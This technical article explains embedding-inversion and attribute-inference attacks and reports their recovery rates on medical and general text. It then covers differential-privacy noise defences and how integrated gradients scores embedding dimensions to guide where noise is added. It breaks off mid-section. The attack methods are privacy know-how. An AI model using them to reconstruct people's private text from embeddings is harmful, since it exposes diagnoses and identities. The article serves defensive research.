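# Integrated gradients as a guide to which embedding dimensions carry sensitive information and where to add noise

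## Embeddings, what leaks from them, and how noise protects them

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes to represent a piece of text. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots compare texts by comparing their embeddings. An attacker who obtains an embedding can often recover names, illnesses or whole sentences from it, yet companies often store or send embeddings in place of the text because they assume the numbers reveal little. One defence is to add random noise to the numbers before anyone else sees them, but noise strong enough to stop the attacker also makes the embedding less useful. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to add noise only where the sensitive information lies. One candidate for finding those places is integrated gradients (IG), which scores how much each input number contributed to a model's output.

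### What an embedding is and who sees it

Each number in an embedding is one coordinate, or dimension. The simplest embeddings represent single tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token embedding comes from a look-up table with one row per token, so anyone with the table can identify the token by finding the matching row. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) describes how a model computes a sentence embedding. The model looks up a vector for each token, runs the sequence through a neural network that adjusts each vector to its context, and combines the results into a single vector, often by averaging them. This vector has the same number of dimensions whether the text has three words or a hundred. GTR-base, an open text-search model used in many of this field's experiments, produces embeddings with 768 dimensions, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small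 produces embeddings with 1,536. Developers commonly scale the vector to length 1 and measure the similarity of two texts by the angle between their embeddings.

Many parties besides a text's author may hold its embedding. Many businesses rent hosted vector databases, which store embeddings and return the ones nearest to a query. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a setup in which the data owner sends the service only embeddings, never the text. Embeddings also sit in caches and travel between programs, where a thief can copy them. When several machines share the work of running one large language model, the user's side also passes on intermediate hidden states, the vectors that one layer of the model hands to the next. In *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) inferred personal attributes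 from these states by matching them against a list of candidate attributes. On one dataset, the top candidate was right up to 99.7% of the time.

It is tempting to imagine that dimension 212 stands for "illness" and dimension 540 for "place". Nothing in the usual training objective requires that. Song and Raghunathan give the objective for a common type of sentence-embedding model, which learns to pick the true neighbour $x_b$ of a sentence $x_a$ out of a set that also contains random sentences:

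$$P(x_b \mid x_a) = \frac{\exp(\Phi(x_b)\cdot\Phi(x_a))}{\sum_{x}\exp(\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x_a))}$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the embedding of $x$. The formula uses the embeddings only through their dot products, which don't change when both vectors are rotated together. For example, if a patient's sex shifts only the first of two dimensions, rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes it shift both equally, and the model scores exactly as well as before. Other parts of training can break this symmetry because some network layers treat each number separately. Individual dimensions in real models may therefore still have their own meaning, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

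### What attackers recover

Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text, or words in it, from its embedding. Attribute inference means predicting a sensitive property, such as sex, age or authorship, that the text may never state outright. Attribute inference requires little more than an ordinary classifier. Song and Raghunathan trained one on 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, and it could identify the author of a new sentence among hundreds of candidates far better than earlier methods of style analysis.

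Tests of defences often use three inversion attacks. Multi-label classification (MLC), from Song and Raghunathan, trains a small neural network to estimate the probability that each word in a vocabulary occurs in the text. The generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA), from Li, Xu and Song's *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023), feeds the embedding to a GPT-2 language model in place of a first token and trains the model to generate the sentence. Vec2Text, from Morris and colleagues, guesses the text, then repeatedly embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding, and uses a second model to correct the guess.

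All three learn from pairs of texts and embeddings, which an attacker can make at will by sending public text to the embedding service. Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two of them. ALGEN uses a few leaked embeddings to map the victim's embedding space onto one the attacker can already decode. Zero2Text needs no leaked pairs or training, only the ability to query the embedding model.

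How much text an attacker can recover from an embedding depends heavily on the text's length and the effort spent. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from GTR-base embeddings, using 50 rounds of correction and a search over alternative guesses. From an older OpenAI model, they recovered 61% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8% of texts of about 81. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results and confirmed the weakness on longer inputs. They also recovered some passwords, which have no grammar or meaning to help the attacker. The most recent rates come from *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, in which Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran Vec2Text on text-embedding-3-small with inputs of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones word for word.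 Stock phrasings such as "What are the symptoms of..." may have helped with the health questions, but the attack used only five rounds of correction and no wider search, so a more thorough one could recover more.

Exact recovery is often too strict a measure of privacy risk, because an attacker who wants a diagnosis doesn't need the rest of the sentence. In clinical notes with invented names, Morris and colleagues recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) defines leakage as the share of sensitive words that appear in the attacker's reconstruction. For unprotected embeddings of clinical notes, leakage was 88% for sex, 83% for symptoms, 70% for diseases and 58% for age.

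The choice of measure also changes which attack looks dangerous. When Tsai and colleagues trained MLC, a crude classifier, to detect specific sensitive words in a set of general sentences, it found 53% of them, compared with 25% for GEIA and 60% for Vec2Text. Li and colleagues dismissed MLC because it mostly predicts uninformative words like "the". *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025), which reproduced GEIA's results to within one or two per cent, repeats the criticism.

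### Noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a randomised release can reveal about the data behind it. In the local version, each user adds the noise before handing anything over, so nobody has to trust the recipient. Write $M$ for the procedure that adds the noise. It satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every two possible inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every set $O$ of outputs,

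$$\Pr[M(x)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in O].$$

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much an attacker can learn from the noisy output. Suppose an attacker thinks a note is equally likely to mention asthma or diabetes. After seeing the output, the attacker's odds in favor of either one can rise to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1, which is about 2.7 to 1 for ε = 1 and 148 to 1 for ε = 5. At ε = 0 the output reveals nothing, and as ε grows the guarantee weakens until it offers almost no protection. The limit holds for any attack, including those not yet invented, and for any later processing of the output.

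For text this demand is too strong. Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, point out that it forces every word to have a real chance of turning into any other word, however unrelated, which leaves little of the meaning. They turn instead to metric local differential privacy, which brings in a distance $d$ between inputs:

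$$\Pr[M(x)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in O].$$

Only similar texts must now produce outputs that are hard to tell apart, so the attacker may learn that a note concerns the lungs and still be unsure which lung disease it names. Setting the distance to 1 for every pair of different inputs restores the ordinary definition. With any other distance, ε loses its usual meaning. For example, doubling the length of every embedding doubles all distances, so the same ε permits twice the exponent. Feyisetan and colleagues therefore warn that budgets under different distance measures are not comparable with each other or with the ε of ordinary local differential privacy.

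The standard way to meet the metric definition for embeddings is the generalized Laplace mechanism. It releases

$$M(x)=x+Z,\qquad \text{where } Z \text{ has density proportional to } e^{-\varepsilon\lVert z\rVert_2},$$

and $\lVert z\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length of the noise vector. Long noise vectors are exponentially less probable than short ones at any given point, and a smaller ε makes the decline slower. The guarantee follows in one line. The densities of an output $y$ under $x$ and under $x'$ have the ratio $e^{\varepsilon(\lVert y-x'\rVert-\lVert y-x\rVert)}$, and by the triangle inequality this cannot exceed $e^{\varepsilon\lVert x-x'\rVert}$.

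To draw the noise, a program picks a direction uniformly at random and a length from a Gamma distribution. This makes the noise isotropic, meaning equally large on average in every direction. The older Laplace mechanism, which *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (2022) applies to text, instead draws a separate random number for each dimension. Both methods add the same amount of noise, on average, to every dimension.

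### What equal noise costs

Adding noise equally in all dimensions is a problem for embeddings because they have so many dimensions. In $n$ dimensions, the space at distance $r$ from a point grows like $r^{n-1}$. Any particular long noise vector is improbable, but there are so many more possible long vectors that the draw nearly always lands far out. Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, show that the length concentrates around $n/\varepsilon$. The expected squared length is $n(n+1)/\varepsilon^2$, which *One-Shot Coding and Applications* (2025) also gives. Dividing by $n$ and taking the square root gives a typical noise size of $\sqrt{n+1}/\varepsilon$ in each dimension, which increases with the number of dimensions.

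Some of this noise does no harm, because a high-dimensional random vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. When a search engine takes the dot product of a noisy embedding with a query of length 1, the error is only about $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$, much less than the full length of the noise. That is still large enough to require a high ε. With unit-length embeddings of 768 dimensions, where a perfect match scores 1, keeping the error near 0.1 takes an ε of about 277. For two texts at distance 1, the guarantee then allows one to be up to $e^{277}$ (about $10^{120}$) times as likely as the other to produce a given noisy embedding. The formal guarantee is almost meaningless at the setting needed for useful search, so any real protection has to be shown in tests against actual attacks.

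In one such test, Tsai and colleagues added generalized Laplace noise to GTR-base embeddings, trained Vec2Text further on the noisy vectors, and measured the trade-off between leakage and usefulness. For STS12, a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, usefulness is the correlation with those ratings. For FIQA, a set of financial questions, it is a standard score for search quality. All figures are percentages.

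| Budget ε | STS12 leakage | STS12 usefulness | FIQA leakage | FIQA usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 60.1 | 74.3 | 77.4 | 33.6 |
| 40 | 48.5 | 74.0 | 68.9 | 33.5 |
| 20 | 38.2 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 32.2 |
| 10 | 22.3 | 60.7 | 35.2 | 21.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 29.3 | 12.6 | 10.6 |

These budgets depend on the scale of the embeddings in that experiment, so the arithmetic for unit-length vectors does not apply to them. Light noise removes up to about a third of the leakage and barely reduces search quality. Stronger noise does more damage, and reducing leakage on FIQA from 56% to 13% loses two thirds of the search quality. In 2023, Morris and colleagues reported a much better tradeoff, in which a little Gaussian noise cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its original value and reduced retrieval performance by only 2%. However, they claimed this only for naive attacks, and noise protects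 less well against an attacker who trains on noisy embeddings.

Equal noise also causes problems for single words. The usual procedure adds noise to a word's embedding and outputs the word nearest to the result. Asghar and colleagues found that this nearly always returns either the original word or an unrelated one, rather than the synonym one would expect. In their example, a patient "diagnosed with depression" became one diagnosed with "evanston".

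### The hypothesis of concentrated information

If most dimensions carry nothing sensitive, most of that noise is wasted. Tsai and colleagues base their proposed defence, SPARSE, on this idea. They suppose that the information about a given private concept, such as disease names, sits in a small subset of dimensions, which they call privacy neurons. A defender who knew the subset could add strong noise there and leave the rest nearly untouched. Noise whose size differs by direction is called anisotropic.

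Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient of a model's output along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Using it to decide where to add noise assumes that certain embedding dimensions carry sensitive information and that IG can find them. The first assumption could be true even if the second is false.

Tsai and colleagues offer a pilot study as evidence that sensitive dimensions exist. They compared embeddings of the same sentences with and without their sensitive words, and scored each dimension by the largest difference. The top tenth of dimensions had an average score of 0.04, the bottom tenth scored close to zero, and a significance test gave a p-value around $10^{-21}$. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the top tenth of any ranked list of unequal numbers will exceed the bottom tenth. The study shows that dimensions respond unequally, but it doesn't measure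 how much an attacker could still read from the other nine tenths, which a defender needs to know.

The rotation argument suggests why that could be a great deal. If mentioning a disease shifts all 768 dimensions by the same small amount, the information lies along a single direction, but no small set of dimensions holds it. If a tenth of the dimensions are then made too noisy to use, an attacker who ignores them still has a shift $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 95%, of its original size. The hypothesis needs the information to line up with the coordinates, not just to lie in a few directions.

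IG scores describe one model's output. If two dimensions both reveal a patient's sex but the attack model uses only one, the other gets a score of zero, even though a different attacker could read it just as well. So IG could miss sensitive dimensions. Noise that follows the scores may also defeat the model used to compute them even if the information is spread across all the dimensions, because the noise falls on the ones that model depends on. Defeating one attack model is therefore poor evidence that anyone has located the sensitive information.

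A defender can compute integrated gradients scores for an attack model and add the most noise where the scores are high, as Tsai and colleagues do in a variant of SPARSE that assumes full access to the attacker's model. Alternatively, the defender can compute them for the task model, which uses the embedding for its intended purpose, and add the least noise where the scores are high. The second approach helps keep the embedding useful and requires no knowledge of any attacker, but it doesn't estimate where the sensitive information is. The two approaches agree only when the task and the attacker rely on different dimensions. In a search engine for medical records, for example, the dimensions that help match a query about diabetes to the right patients may also reveal the diagnosis, so the first approach would add the most noise to the same dimensions where the second would add the least.

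## How integrated gradients scores the dimensions of an embedding

A defender who uses integrated gradients to decide where to add noise needs one score for each embedding dimension. The calculation is the same whether the scores come from an attack model or a task model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. The method takes the difference between a model's output on the actual input and its output on a reference input, and divides that difference among the input's coordinates.

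### The formula

Let $f$ be a model that takes in a list of numbers and returns a single number, such as an attack model's estimate of the probability that a text mentions diabetes. Let $x$ be the embedding and $x'$ the baseline, the reference input. The score of dimension $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the embedding. The partial derivative at each point is the rate at which the output changes when only dimension $i$ changes. The integral averages that rate along the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the total change in dimension $i$.

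The gradient at $x$ alone can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output isn't 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, IG averages a gradient of 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, multiplies by 2, and gets 1. Similarly, when an attack model is almost certain of a diagnosis, its output probability has nearly levelled off, so the plain gradient can be close to zero for the texts that leak most.

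The scores add up to the change in the output. To see this, write $g(\alpha)=f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ for the output along the path. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$f(x)-f(x')=\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x).$$

This property, called completeness, gives the scores the same unit as $f$. If $f$ is a probability, a score of 0.2 attributes 20 percentage points of the rise to that dimension.

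The derivation needs $f$ to be reasonably smooth along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that $f$ be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this isn't enough. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ meets the condition but has no partial derivatives at any point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). They proved completeness for functions that have a bounded rate of change and are differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. This covers common networks unless the path runs along a stretch where the function isn't differentiable.

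### A worked example with two baselines

For example, a model with three inputs might compute $f=3x_1+x_1x_2$. Its output at (1, 2, 5) is 5, and the third input has no effect on the output.

With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the path is $(\alpha,2\alpha,5\alpha)$. The derivative for the first dimension is $3+x_2=3+2\alpha$, which averages 4, and the dimension changes by 1, so its score is 4. The derivative for the second is $x_1=\alpha$, which averages ½, and the dimension changes by 2, so its score is 1. The third scores 0. The total is 5, as completeness requires.

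Suppose the baseline is instead (0, 2, 5), where the output is also 0. Only the first dimension changes between the baseline and the input, and the output's derivative with respect to it is 5 along the whole path, so the scores are 5, 0 and 0.

Changing only the baseline has moved the second dimension from second place to a tie with a dimension that the model ignores. Both sets of scores are correct. With the zero baseline, IG splits the product $x_1x_2$ equally between its two factors. With the other baseline, $x_2$ starts at its final value, so all the credit for the product goes to $x_1$. A defender who adds noise only to dimensions with scores above zero would therefore protect the second dimension with the zero baseline but not with the other.

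### Computing the integral

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\tfrac km(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each point requires one gradient computation. Completeness provides a check on the approximation, because the scores should add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, which takes only two runs of the model to compute. In the example with the zero baseline, the approximate scores are $4+1/m$, $1+1/m$ and 0, so their total exceeds the correct value of 5 by $2/m$. Four steps give 5.5, which is 10% too high, and 20 steps give 5.1, which is 2% too high.

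Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, and they advise using more if it is further off. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) tried 50 to 1,000 steps on a RoBERTa language model that rates how strongly a text expresses goal-directed action. The error fell little after about 300 steps. But when they deleted the highest-scoring words and measured how far the output moved, the results were almost identical for every number of steps they tried. Ranking the words may therefore take far fewer steps than getting an accurate total.

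The check tests only the total, so it misses errors in the 768 separate scores if they cancel out. It also doesn't show whether the baseline is a good one, since both sets of scores in the example add up to 5.

### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG from axioms, because they found that experiments couldn't separate a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving model. Besides completeness, the main axioms are:

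- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one dimension and the outputs differ, that dimension gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however their internals differ.
- Dummy: a dimension that never affects the output scores zero.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores.
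- Symmetry: if swapping two dimensions never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

IG satisfies all of these. The 2017 paper also made two claims that were wrong as stated. The first was that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. The second was that the straight line is the only path that also respects symmetry.

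The first result relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, where costs never fall as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share. Neural network outputs, however, can fall as well as rise. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that without those restrictions the axioms also allow methods that use routes that double back, which the theorem had excluded. They repaired the result by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if moving towards the input never lowers the output. The remaining methods average over routes that never double back.

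Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim with a route that is straight when two dimensions start equal and end equal, and curved otherwise. The symmetry axiom applies only in the equal case, so it doesn't rule out this route. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved that IG is unique under several stronger sets of axioms. One set adds the requirement that the scores stay the same when a dimension's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

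That requirement covers stretching or shifting one dimension, but not rotating the axes. For example, if an output equals the first of two dimensions and the input is (1, 0) with a zero baseline, the scores are 1 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees and adjusting the model to match changes the scores to ½ and ½. This matters for embeddings because the usual training objective leaves their rotation partly arbitrary, which makes the scores partly arbitrary too.

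The uniqueness result is also only as persuasive as its axioms. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the whole path. The Shapley value, a rival method that switches dimensions from baseline to input one at a time and averages the resulting changes in output over every order, gives each dimension ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". The axioms also don't determine which baseline to use.

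### Which output, and which layer

An inversion attack produces a whole sentence, but IG explains only one number, so the defender has to choose a number to represent the leak. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which compares IG scores with brain recordings, illustrates the choices involved. It applied IG to the model's raw score for the word that actually came next in a story, rather than for the model's top prediction. When the tokenizer split the actual word into pieces, the paper used only the first piece. Doing the same with a long disease name would base the IG scores on a fragment that many harmless words may share.

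A classifier trained to detect one property is a simpler target for IG. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding and steering concepts in language models, trains a linear classifier to detect a concept in the model's hidden vectors and applies IG to it. For a linear output with weights $w_i$, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the IG score is $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$. This score depends on the baseline but not on the path. Applying IG to the probability instead of the raw output multiplies every dimension's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With a deep attack model, the path can affect the scores, and switching from the raw output to the probability can change the ranking.

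The defender must also choose where the path runs. One option is a straight line through the space of sentence embeddings. The other starts from the token vectors, interpolates those, and follows what happens to the sentence embedding $h$ as they change. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, point out that the straight line through the tokens then becomes a curve in the later layer. If $r(\alpha)$ is the line through the tokens, the score of embedding dimension $j$ is

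$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\big(h(r(\alpha))\big)\,\frac{d\,h_j(r(\alpha))}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

If the two options have the same endpoints, they give the same total but can divide it differently among the dimensions. Along the curve, a dimension's value may rise and then fall back, so the dimension can get a nonzero score even if its value ends where it began.

### Which baseline

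Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. For text, they use the all-zero vector. This vector corresponds to no word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero, so the all-zero vector represents a complete lack of importance.

A zero baseline can fail for sentence embeddings. If the task model compares embeddings by their angle, its output doesn't change along the line from zero to $x$, so the scores add up to zero however good the match is. The individual scores also don't converge as the number of steps $m$ grows, because the gradient grows like $1/\alpha$ near zero. The sum over steps multiplies every score by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$, which is 3.6 for 20 steps and 6.3 for 300. The plain dot product with a query $q$ avoids both problems and gives dimension $i$ the score $x_iq_i$.

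The average embedding is an alternative baseline. However, any dimension that matches the baseline scores zero, so an average baseline hides dimensions whose value in this text is typical. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn describe the same problem in images, where a black baseline gives no credit to the black pixels of a blackbird. Averaging the scores over many baselines reduces this problem. The scores then add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the average output at the baselines.

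Aghababaei and colleagues compared four baselines for the RoBERTa model: zeros, the average token vector, the padding token (which fills unused space in an input) and the mask token (which marks a hidden word). In the word-deletion tests, the first three performed about equally, and the mask token performed slightly but consistently worse. But the mask token had the smallest completeness error, so a small error doesn't indicate that a baseline is good.

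In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about the mask token for BERT and DistilBERT, two related language models. For an input of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding. They also report better scores with mask tokens. The best baseline probably depends on the model and how it was trained.

One way to make a baseline meaningful is to include it in the model's training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B to fill in masked text at every level of masking, up to a fully masked passage. The mask token therefore has a learned meaning of "no information at this position". This helps with scoring tokens, but a sentence-embedding model would need its own learned baseline that represents no information.

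### Points on the path that match no text

Even with a sensible baseline, nearly all the points between it and the embedding correspond to no text. A token table has finitely many rows, so a straight line between two of them usually misses all the others. Sentence embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, but the line between two of them passes through the inside. If the two are perpendicular, the midpoint has a length of about 0.71. An attack model trained on real embeddings was not trained on such points, so nothing in its training controls its gradients there.

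Language models give outputs for vectors between two word embeddings, but those outputs don't always fall between the outputs for the two words. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) interpolates between word embeddings in six models. In about 20% of cases, the output at in-between vectors differed from simple interpolation by more than the paper's threshold of 0.05.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) compared IG with the gradient at the actual input to find which words led LLaMA-3.2 to predict "liberal" in a sentence that mentioned Columbia. The gradient at the input pointed to "Columbia", while IG with a zero baseline put far too much weight on the first few tokens. Gradients near the baseline were so large that they dominated IG's average, and they were concentrated on early positions, where transformers tend to put excess attention regardless of the text.

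They also ran a larger test on six models and two tasks, comparing IG with input times gradient, which uses only the gradient at the input. They removed the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. When they removed tokens by setting their vectors to zero, input times gradient clearly beat IG in six of the twelve model-task combinations, roughly tied in five and lost in one. They then repeated the test with padding tokens instead of zeros. The table shows some of the results for LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on distant context. Larger falls are better.

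| Model | IG, zeros | Input × gradient, zeros | IG, padding | Input × gradient, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

IG does worse on LLaMA whichever way tokens are removed. On Gemma, the gap disappears when tokens are replaced with padding, so it depends on how tokens are removed as much as on the quality of the scores. Liu and colleagues also used only 20 steps, the bottom of the usual range, so numerical error may account for part of IG's worse results. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer language and vision-language models, found IG the most reliable of three gradient methods. The other two were the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it, so this result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues.

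Another response, from Sinha Roy and Kundu, is to bend the path towards real words. They place evenly spaced points on the straight line, replace each with a nearby word, and adjust that word's coordinates so that each coordinate moves in only one direction along the path. On a set of film-review sentences, removing the top 20% of words by this method's scores lowered DistilBERT's confidence by 0.39, compared with 0.25 for ordinary IG. The method also did better than ordinary IG in most of the other comparisons. But its median completeness error was 15% to 31%, far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues aim for, and the adjusted points no longer match real words exactly.

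All of these experiments rank words, but placing noise requires ranking dimensions. A method that ranks words correctly could still rank dimensions incorrectly.

### From many scores to one per dimension

With token vectors, IG produces one score for each dimension of each token. Most published work combines these scores across dimensions to get one number per word. Sinha Roy and Kundu add up the signed scores, AxBench adds up the absolute values, and *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models rely less on misleading cues, takes the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm). A defender has to combine the scores across tokens instead, to get one number per dimension.

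The ranking of dimensions can depend on how their scores are combined across tokens. Suppose one dimension scores 3, 0, 0 and 0 on four tokens and another scores 1 on each. The second ranks higher by the sum of absolute values (4 to 3), but the first ranks higher by the L2 norm (3 to 2).

A negative score means that the dimension pushed the output down, which can be just as revealing as a positive score. If a classifier's output is the probability that a patient is female, a dimension that scores +0.3 for women and −0.3 for men is an excellent clue to sex. Over a balanced set of patients, its signed scores average zero, while its absolute scores average 0.3. Chen and colleagues also note that large changes in attribution can cancel out in a plain sum. Absolute values avoid this, but they no longer add up to the change in the output, so the completeness check has to be done before taking them.

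Finally, the defender can score each text separately or average the scores over a large collection. Separate scores reflect what is sensitive in each text, but because they depend on the text, noise shaped by them can itself reveal something about it. An average over public texts avoids this problem and only has to be computed once. But it can miss a dimension that matters only for a rare disease, because thousands of texts that never mention the disease will pull that dimension's average towards zero.

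## What the scores prove in theory, and where they mislead

A high integrated gradients score means the method assigns one dimension part of the difference between a model's output on one input and its output on one baseline. Under the dummy axiom, a dimension scores zero if the model's output does not depend on it.

Both conclusions depend on choices the defender makes. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so anyone who publishes scores should also publish the reference input and the path. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts IG's explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes clear which question the scores are used to answer.

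The scores don't prove that it is safe to leave low-scoring dimensions alone, that only a few dimensions carry the sensitive information, or that noise on high-scoring dimensions will stop the attack. A defender wants to draw these conclusions, but small examples show that each can be false.

### Low scores on dimensions that leak

Suppose an embedding stores a secret $s$ in two dimensions, so that $x_1=x_2=s$, where $s$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and −1 for everyone else. An attack model that computes $f=x_1$ recovers the secret perfectly. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the first dimension a score of $s$ and the second a score of zero. A defender who trusts the scores adds heavy noise to $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ alone. The original attack model fails, but a new attacker can train on the noisy embeddings, learn to use $x_2$, and recover the secret as accurately as before.

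IG scores correctly describe used information, meaning the information a given model uses from the embedding. But the defender needs to know about encoded information, which includes anything that some model could extract from it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same split in health records. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They then computed Shapley values in two ways. The version that ignores correlations between the inputs, which they call "true to the model", gave BMI zero because the model doesn't use it. The version that accounts for them, which they call "true to the data", gave BMI some of the credit. IG is also true to the model. For a linear model, with the average input as baseline, its formula is identical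 to the first version's.

The same researchers also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Scores that were true to the data recovered more of the 40 genes than scores that were true to the model. Training with a penalty that includes the squared weights also helped. Such a penalty tends to spread a linear model's weight across correlated inputs, which spreads the scores too. In the two-dimensional example, it favours $f=(x_1+x_2)/2$, which gives each dimension half the score.

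This remedy still gives a low score to a dimension that holds a scaled-down copy of the secret. If $x_2$ is $s/10$, the solution with the smallest squared weights gives $x_2$ about 1% of the score, even though the sign of $x_2$ always reveals the secret.

Chance can also determine which copy a model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) note in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two inputs are nearly interchangeable, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so a single fixed ranking must be wrong about at least one of the models. Using SHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values, they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Madsen and colleagues call such disagreement the Rashomon problem and conclude that even faithful explanations can be arbitrary.

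Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging scores over at least 25 separately trained models, which gives interchangeable inputs roughly equal scores. A defender could do the same with 25 attack models, but any dimension that all 25 ignored would still have an average score of zero, even if it carried a lot of sensitive information.

### High scores on dimensions that reveal nothing

The opposite error is also possible. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a case in which one input mixes the secret with a disturbance and another contains only the disturbance:

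$$x_1=s+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta.$$

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, $x_1=s+\eta$ and $x_2=\eta$, where $s$ is the secret and $\eta$ is an independent disturbance, which might be an effect of the note's length. The model $f=x_1-x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. If $s=1$ and $\eta=3$, the IG scores with a zero baseline are 4 and −3. The second dimension has a large score even though it is independent of the secret, so an attacker who had only that dimension could do no better than chance.

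Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age gets a score even though it doesn't predict the disease.

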